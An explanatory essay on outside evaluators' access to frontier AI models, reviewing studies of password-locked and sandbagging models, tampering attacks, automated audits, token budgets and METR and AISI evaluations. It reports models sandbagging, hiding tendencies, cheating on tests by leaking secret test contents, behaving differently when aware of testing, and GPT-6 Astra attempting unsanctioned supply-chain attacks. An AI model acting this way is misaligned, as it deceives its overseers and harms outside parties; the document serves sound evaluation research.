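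Bowen and colleagues' table is also harder to apply to a model with two levels of access, because it treats each model as having one set of safeguards. The public version of a dangerous model may belong in the row for models that refuse reliably, while the restricted version would often comply with the same requests. For customers with restricted access, the main safeguard is the developer's choice of whom to admit. Testing neither version evaluates that choice, although testing the restricted version shows what the wrong person could get the model to do if admitted.

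### Whether one safety argument is enough

Bowen and colleagues discuss the objection, based on safety cases, that a developer may not need both sets of results. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from engineering, and the definition they cite is from a 1997 British defence standard. According to the objection, a developer could show either that its model is incapable of serious harm even without safeguards, in which case how often it refuses doesn't matter for safety, or that its safeguards hold, in which case what it could do without them doesn't matter. Either argument would be enough, so the developer could stop testing once it had one.

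Companies' reports in early 2025 roughly followed this logic. Anthropic mainly argued that its models lacked certain dangerous capabilities, and Google emphasized that its models were refusing more often.

Bowen and colleagues reply that safety tests should also help companies and governments plan. Refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the developer's methods are likely to work on a later, more dangerous one. Capability tests on a model with strong safeguards show how much harm could result if someone bypassed them.

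This reply is stronger against developers that rely on safeguards than against those that rely on the model being incapable of serious harm. A model that can't do serious harm is safe even if its weights are stolen, so the refusal tests add little to the decision about that model and are mostly useful for preparing for the next one. Safeguards protect much less against theft, since a thief who takes the weights escapes most of them. To decide how much to spend on protecting the weights, the developer needs to know what a thief would gain, and tests of the safeguarded version won't provide a useful estimate.

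The single argument may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has missed a dangerous capability and a 20% chance that its safeguards would fail. If the developer relies only on the model lacking the capability, the risk is 10%. If it also has safeguards and the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 2%. They may not be independent, since a model with hidden abilities might also be better at getting around the safeguards, but a second argument should usually lower the risk.

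Some critics doubt that anyone can show that a model lacks a capability, because new prompts or tools may always reveal capabilities the tests missed. Bowen and colleagues accept that capability results are lower bounds and advise policymakers to leave a safety margin. They think the uncertainty makes tests without safeguards more necessary, since decision-makers still have to prepare for the worst case. The uncertainty also weakens the objection they were answering, because a developer that can't be sure of its single argument has a good reason to want another.

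If the developer's argument relies on a public model's safeguards, outsiders can attack those safeguards and see whether the developer's claims hold up. If the developer argues instead that the model is incapable, tests of the safeguarded version could disprove this by finding a dangerous ability. They could hardly confirm it, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

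## Experiments on hidden capabilities and depth of access

Nobody knows for certain what a real model can do, so evaluators can't tell what their tests missed. To avoid this problem, some researchers have hidden an ability or tendency in a model and then checked which kinds of access reveal it.

### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out without supplying the capability itself. A prompt that asks the model to translate like a professional would count, but one that includes a French–English dictionary would not. The capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

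To lock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on two kinds of example. For a question *x*, the pairs of prompt and answer were

(*x*, a weak model's answer) and (password + *x* + password, a strong model's answer).

Without the password, the locked models performed roughly as well as the weak model. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and for most tasks the weak model had 1 billion. The tasks included coding, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

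Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks that needed long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less than a whole program does. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. Training worked much less well when the examples came from a subject the researchers had never locked.

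The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised them above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their performance with the password, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation by Anthropic, which looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. An outside evaluator would have the same problem testing a model that is better at a task than any expert the evaluator can hire.

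Evaluators who can recognize a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and fault-finding, but in mathematics the locked model usually performed too poorly to produce answers worth reinforcing. If 10% of attempts are correct, a round yields about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set, but if only 0.1% are correct, a round has about a 53% chance of yielding none (0.999^640 ≈ 0.53).

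One worry about these results is that a lock added by fine-tuning might come off more easily than one formed during a model's original training, because fine-tuning makes shallow changes. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models of 18 million parameters that had the lock from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations, but still few. This supports the main result, although the models only had to apply simple functions to short strings of numbers.

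The experiment is not a fair test of prompting because the researchers did not specifically try to make the locks resist jailbreaks. A later contest compared prompting and fine-tuning more directly.

### A blind contest over sandbagging

Real evaluators also don't know whether a model is hiding anything. Blind contests, often called auditing games, reproduce this uncertainty. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and others, describes an early contest, held in 2025, in which three of four teams found an objective that the organizers had trained a model to conceal (mentioned in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but the contest did not test whether the teams would also report hidden objectives in harmless models.

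In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at AISI, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic describe an experiment in which a red team prepared five models, some of them harmless, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The blue team had the models' weights, which is deeper access than any developer reported giving evaluators in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could fine-tune them.

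Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama on most tasks unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks. Its "password" was two-space indentation in the description of its tools, instead of the usual four, which improved its performance. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

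| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on capture-the-flag tasks; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

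The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin would get two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Its probability estimates probably overstate its confidence, because to win it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one.

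Reading the models' answers failed because the red team had trained Cedar to match the smaller model's probabilities for each token. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8, a plausible mistake for a weak model. With the password, it gave the correct answer, 11. An automated reader also found "strong evidence" of sandbagging in the harmless Baobab, partly because its accuracy of 49.9% seemed suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of the reference model that the testing team had been told to trust, but its clumsy mistakes seemed suspicious because the team expected a larger model to do better.

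Prompting did not help much either. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Several harmless models improved at least as much as Cedar, so an improvement was not evidence of sandbagging. The team also failed to get the models to incriminate themselves.

Access to internals gave better evidence, but the team couldn't tell when to believe it. The team used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks. They also flagged the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended, and gave a false alarm on Maple that disappeared when the researchers later used a larger set of ordinary conversations for comparison. On Oak, the probes did not work at all. The team gave little weight to the probe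 results, even though no other method had caught Cedar.

Fine-tuning worked best. The blue team trained Cedar on one correct demonstration of a task, which raised its scores above the level that the password unlocked. In a later check, the same method raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. During the contest, the team had enough access to Oak and Yew but not enough time, so it did not try this method on Oak and did not train Yew at all.

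Some false alarms would have occurred even with more time. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, although Baobab had no hidden ability. Fine-tuning can also exaggerate the size of a hidden ability. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so some of its training gain probably came from learning the task.

Training to stop refusals did not expose either sandbagging model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks got worse. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Felix Hofstätter and others, had recovered password-locked skills this way, but often with training data closer to the test questions. This matters for evaluators who receive a helpful-only model, because a model that answers every question may still give deliberately poor answers to some.

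Training on other tasks was no substitute for training on the task being tested. One science demonstration raised Cedar's capture-the-flag score by 17 points, but training Oak on tasks where it was not sandbagging did not raise its score. Greenblatt and colleagues had found much the same when they trained on subjects they had not locked. An evaluator therefore needs at least one good demonstration of the dangerous task itself, which may be hard to write and dangerous to share.

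Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can fine-tune it and take the highest score, without determining why the score rose. That is sensible for setting safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model was deceiving its developer, which could be the more alarming discovery. The evidence comes from ten models, including those in a trial round, and one blue team, which is too little to estimate a detection rate for any method.

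### Tampering as a conservative estimate

Fine-tuning could also help evaluators account for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Evaluators can't try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 strings of just 20 tokens.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that evaluators could test a model under attacks more powerful than any its users could make, just as engineers design a building to bear several times its expected load. Che and colleagues changed the model's weights or activations directly, which an ordinary API user can't do.

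They used 65 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. All but one were checkpoints from eight methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Each attack had to work on any question, so it couldn't supply the answer itself. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP, the benchmark that Bowen and colleagues used for chemistry. Guessing would score about 25%.

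| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to the five prompt attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, because the score barely rose above chance, but tampering recovered almost all of it. Only the method designed to resist tampering did so reasonably well, and it impaired the model's fluency. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, so anyone with the weights or an unrestricted fine-tuning service could easily have run them.

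For a closed model, it is more useful to know whether tampering predicts what clever prompts could do. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat AISI's own attacks, which the researchers outside AISI had not seen, on 60 of the models. Testers can therefore usually treat a good fine-tuning result as an upper limit on what prompts will achieve, but the five exceptions show that prompts can sometimes exceed it.

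A tampering test can greatly overestimate the danger from prompt attacks. Prompt attacks gained 2 points against representation rerouting, while tampering gained 40. A developer that treated the second figure as the danger from ordinary customers might impose much stricter safeguards than it needs. Combining both kinds of test improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 with prompt attacks alone to 0.83 with tampering added. The improvement is modest, and it comes from small models of one family answering multiple-choice questions.

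### Automated audits of hidden tendencies

Human contests are expensive, and participants can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the blue team with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only researchers from Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The experiment tested for tendencies, so it doesn't directly show how well the same tools would find a dangerous skill.

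The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. This scoring is generous, since a real evaluator who named ten possible problems would give the developer little to act on.

With ordinary chat, the agent identified the right tendency in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were black-box tools, meaning they didn't use the model's internal activations. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied inputs for an unusual way of prompting the target, such as having it continue raw text or write the user's next message. A developer's ordinary chat interface may not allow this kind of prompting. An evaluator could therefore gain a lot from finer control over the model's input, even with only black-box access.

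Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3% because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

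Access to internals sometimes revealed something ordinary chat had missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this once in 16 runs with chat alone and 8 times with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret. But it found this 15 times with a better way of choosing prompts. None of the internal tools helped with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, while making that model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the bias in nearly every run.

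Some failures came from the agent rather than the tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use raw text completion, it never did. A more capable investigator might also use the internal tools better, so the results don't set a limit on what white-box access can achieve. They do suggest that evaluators will need time and skill to benefit from such access.

### The argument for white-box access

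Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, before most of these experiments. They argue that evaluators can't form a general understanding of a system from inputs and outputs alone, because there are too many possible inputs to test and the choice of inputs biases the result. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

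They also object that black-box testers can't study the parts of a system separately. If a request fails, testers may not know whether the model or a filter stopped it. This is true of tests through the ordinary API, but it isn't really an argument for seeing the model's internals. A developer can solve much of the problem by switching the filters off or labelling which layer blocked the request, as OpenAI did for some of its red-teamers.

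Casper and colleagues want evaluators to be able to use gradients to find attacks efficiently, activations to study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tuning to find dormant abilities. They class fine-tuning as white-box access. They also ask for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, code and the results of internal tests. This can help an evaluator decide where to look, which would have been valuable to a blue team short of time.

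*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, is more favourable to black-box testing and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access and measure how the system behaves. The two positions are compatible, since a test can be necessary without being sufficient. But the results apply only to the version tested and the conditions of the test, and a model that can recognize a test may behave differently elsewhere.

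Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, argues for deeper access mainly because of evaluation awareness. Its evidence includes an experiment that Apollo and OpenAI ran together on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages of reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the two halves of the experiment used different sets of runs, but the effects are consistent. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning as it worked, which an ordinary API does not allow.

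Apollo Research therefore asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by changing its activations, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also wants them to have the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. This last request seems the easiest to defend, because the developer has already built the tools and judged them useful.

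The controlled experiments support the case for fine-tuning much better than the case for reading activations. Fine-tuning revealed hidden skills in all three studies that tried it, though it also produced false alarms in one. Apollo Research says that a warning sign in a model's activations is harder to train away than one in its answers. That may be right, but the sandbagging contest did not test it, because the rules barred the red team from training its models against white-box detectors. Even without such training, a few double negatives confused the probes.

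Casper and colleagues are also not independent of Apollo Research. Three of Casper's co-authors on the 2024 paper worked there, and the company would use the access it is asking for. The argument may still be right, but the overlap is a reason to give more weight to the experiments than to the number of people making the same case.

### Planted and natural behaviour

A weakness of all these contests is that someone planted the hidden behaviour. *Would this change your answer?*, an August 2026 paper on testing explanations of model behaviour, notes that results can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviour will also find behaviour that arises naturally.

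Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success depended on how they had planted a tendency in the model. The agent's average success across tools was as high as 51.3% when they had trained the model on documents describing the tendency, but 22.2% when they had used example conversations and the stronger training against confession. In the second case, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models is more like a frontier model that develops a bad tendency by itself.

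Planted behaviour is probably easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally, for several reasons. A password lock is a simple rule, while a natural weakness might depend on context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a small, readable trace in a model's activations, which helps white-box tools. And if a model underperformed in pursuit of its own goals, training might fail to remove the behaviour, for example because the model did well only on tasks that looked like training.

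Planted sandbagging can also be harder to find than sandbagging that arises without special training. Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging policy directly into Cedar, so Cedar never had to work out when to fail or how to make its mistakes look natural. A model without such training might have to reason about both, and an evaluator who could read its chain of thought might catch it. In the trial round, the red team made a sandbagger by distilling instructions to underperform, and that model sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, but they offer no strong assurance of this.

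The experiments therefore probably overstate how well fine-tuning reveals hidden capabilities, and may understate how much testers can learn from reading what models write. Such reading could become less useful, since OpenAI has already found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

Ordinary refusal training offers a more realistic comparison. Developers use it for their own reasons, and it hides abilities that the model still has. It is also easy to remove, as it was from Bowen and colleagues' Llama 3 models. Che and colleagues found that tampering worked on every safety-trained model they tested, including some built to resist jailbreaks. The case for giving evaluators fine-tuning access or a helpful-only model depends on experiments with planted behaviour only when the concern is that a model is deceiving its testers, not when its abilities are hidden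 behind refusals.

### Compute as a separate limit

An evaluator with a helpful-only model, full access to its weights and no reason to suspect sandbagging can still get a misleadingly low score by stopping the model too early. Agents work through long tasks by reading and writing tokens, and each token costs money, so most evaluators set a limit and record the task as a failure if the agent reaches it.

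The Decoder reports that *More compute, more capability*, a summer 2026 post from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. The number of tokens an agent needed rose as a power law with the time a human expert would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions.

These round figures give a rough idea of what a limit does. If *t* is the time a human needs and *N* the number of tokens, a power law has the form

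*N* = *k* × *t*^*a*.

Going from one minute to one hour multiplies *t* by 60 and *N* by about 1,000, so *a* is about ln 1,000 ÷ ln 60 ≈ 1.7. Going from one hour to a 40-hour working week gives about 1.9. With *a* around 1.8, doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by about 3.5. An evaluator who spends ten times as much can expect the agent to finish tasks only about 3.6 times as long. Small budget increases therefore do little to help the agent finish the longest tasks, which are often the most worrying.

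To keep results comparable over time, the AI Security Institute (AISI) allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Under that limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI says this limit leads it to underestimate what frontier models can do. On a task called The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, no model it tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is twelve times the limit, so a test capped at 2.5 million tokens would have scored all of those models at zero, with or without safeguards.

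A fixed token limit can also hide progress. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular raised the token budgets on a set of private cyber tasks, AISI found substantial gains for both older and newer models, but newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Two models might therefore look similar with a small budget and very different with a large one, which an attacker with enough money could use.

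MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (July 2026) that AISI wants readers to interpret any estimate of a model's cyber risk in light of the budget behind it. AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Access to a helpful-only model is therefore much less useful to outside evaluators if the developer caps the number of queries, or if they have only three days and can't afford billions of tokens.

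Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting scores at several token budgets. If the score levels off well before the largest budget, more tokens alone probably wouldn't change the result much. If it is still rising at the largest budget, as it was for the newer models in AISI's and Irregular's tests, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

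## Evaluations done with deeper access

Evaluators have also had more than ordinary API access to real frontier models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed the forms this access had taken so far: tests through an API, a few internal documents, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, one staff interview, and companies' private assurances about specific claims. The list does not include fine-tuning or access to activations. Reports on real models therefore mostly concern what an evaluator gains from fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and facts that only the developer knows.

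### METR's work from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In February 2025, METR evaluated GPT-4.5 in partnership with OpenAI, running its own tests and making a first attempt at checking a developer's internal results. Checking results can save an evaluator a lot of work, because the developer has usually run more tests than an outsider could repeat in a week. But an evaluator that checks only the results it receives won't learn of any the developer left out.

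In August 2025, METR had an AI model review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote during its tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" about whether anything might make the results misleading.

METR needed the checklist partly to interpret GPT-5's reasoning. If OpenAI had penalized the model during training for writing about deception, it might have learned to leave such thoughts out, and their absence would be weak evidence that the model wasn't deceptive. OpenAI knows whether it did this, but an evaluator can't easily tell from the reasoning alone.

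In November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances about the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table lists the main assurances and, for each one, the mistake METR might have made if that assurance had been false.

| OpenAI's assurance | Possible mistake if it was false |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Taking suppression for a lack of ability |
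| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Taking clean reasoning for honest effort |
| OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Reporting scores far below what OpenAI could get |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | Missing an ability that OpenAI had already found |
| The measured capabilities fitted the increase in training compute | Overlooking an unusual jump in ability |
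| The model performed no security-critical functions at OpenAI without some human oversight | Overlooking an easy chance for the model to tamper with evidence |

METR says it did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true. OpenAI gave it more detail in private, so the published wording may be looser than what METR saw. Even so, words such as "direct" and "drastically" would allow an honest company to omit something useful, such as a technique that moderately raised the model's scores.

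METR could check some things itself. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model seemed to do worse with OpenAI's Codex software than with METR's. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. None of this would have changed METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or surviving independently of humans.

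METR was less sure about sandbagging. It found no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning, and the scores matched expectations, but it described its evidence as weak. OpenAI's assurances mattered most here because METR was less able to settle this question by testing than any other.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

By June 2026, METR had the broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier, including the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "helpful-only or rail-free model variants" without specifying whether the two terms mean the same thing.

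METR still could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted such attempts.

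| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

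Small differences on long tasks have a large effect on the estimate. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths, roughly of the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes, imply that *b* is about 0.8. If the same value held for GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would correspond to success rates of about 57%, 85% and 94% on eight-hour tasks. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person eight hours or longer, so the scoring of about a dozen tasks could account for a 24-fold difference. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice of how to count cheating had changed the estimate by a factor of only 1.4.

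METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. The highest is also well beyond the range in which METR trusts its task suite. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated time horizons below 20 hours as too short for the dangers it was considering. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one estimate is below 20 hours and two are far above, so whether the same argument applies would depend on how METR counted the cheating.

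METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. These led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures.

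Removing safeguards could not have solved this problem. It lets the evaluator test tasks the model had refused, but doesn't show whether the model could honestly solve the tasks it cheated on. METR published no separate time horizon for the railfree version. Such an estimate might have shown whether the safeguards lowered the score, but the cheating would probably have made it just as uncertain. Clearer rules and better-protected tests seem more likely to help. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

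OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. The argument is weaker if those tendencies are harder to see than ordinary cheating. METR recognizes this and says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much *less*, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

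Apollo Research's tests raised a similar difficulty. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognized tests less often, or it may have recognized them without saying so. Testers who can read the chain of thought can't tell which happened if the model leaves the thought out of its text.

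### Assessing companies instead of single models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed each company's internal use of AI instead of one model about to be released. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast its work was progressing.

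METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

Apollo Research's objection that tests just before release come too late applies to this kind of risk. A public model may also be less capable than the company's best internal model, and an evaluator with only the public model can't close that gap by switching off its safeguards.

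The non-public information also helped METR decide how far to trust the models' written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that information about the models' architecture established that none of the companies' most capable models could reason step by step at length without writing the steps down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An evaluator would struggle to establish from thousands of transcripts that the architecture limits what a model could hide, but the information about architecture still came from the companies.

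METR says its broad analysis and deep access let it set limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, information from the companies and public evidence, and gave little weight to artificial tests of models' tendencies. With several kinds of evidence, a failure of one measurement, like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, does less damage to the overall conclusion. But readers can't easily repeat a judgement based on so much private material.

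METR had tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026, and its second exercise covers August to October. It has also continued to evaluate individual models, and lists a partnership evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026.

### Reviewing a developer's own argument

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In a review like this, the developer makes the argument, and METR judges whether the evidence supports it, with access to material the public doesn't see.

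The earliest of these reviews is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer with both can see what the public version leaves out and judge whether the omissions matter.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, finds the evidence generally clear but says that more analysis would improve some parts.

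METR was more critical of another Anthropic report from February 2026, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

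METR agreed with the Anthropic Risk Report's conclusion about automated R&D because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

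Testing the model through an API would not have uncovered the miscounted answer. Reviews can catch errors in a developer's reasoning that testers never see, and they don't require a version of the model without safeguards. They are less useful for detecting evidence that the developer failed to collect. METR's agreement also depended on the absence of reports from the public, which can't be used as evidence before a model is launched.

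### AISI's tests without classifiers

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are a clearer case of an evaluator learning something because safeguards were removed. After the July 2026 incident, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether OpenAI's models would attack outsiders during a cyber test. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. AISI had access to the full chain of thought and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers.

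The test used 100 scenarios. In each, the model had to solve a difficult cyber challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of the earlier attempts, like those that long-running agents use to continue when their context window fills up. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so the tested model could not reach a real network.

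GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. The rates might have been higher with more time, since some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake identity, often because it couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA. This also complicates the comparison between models, because a model that is better at setting up fake accounts will complete more attacks even if it is no more willing to start one.

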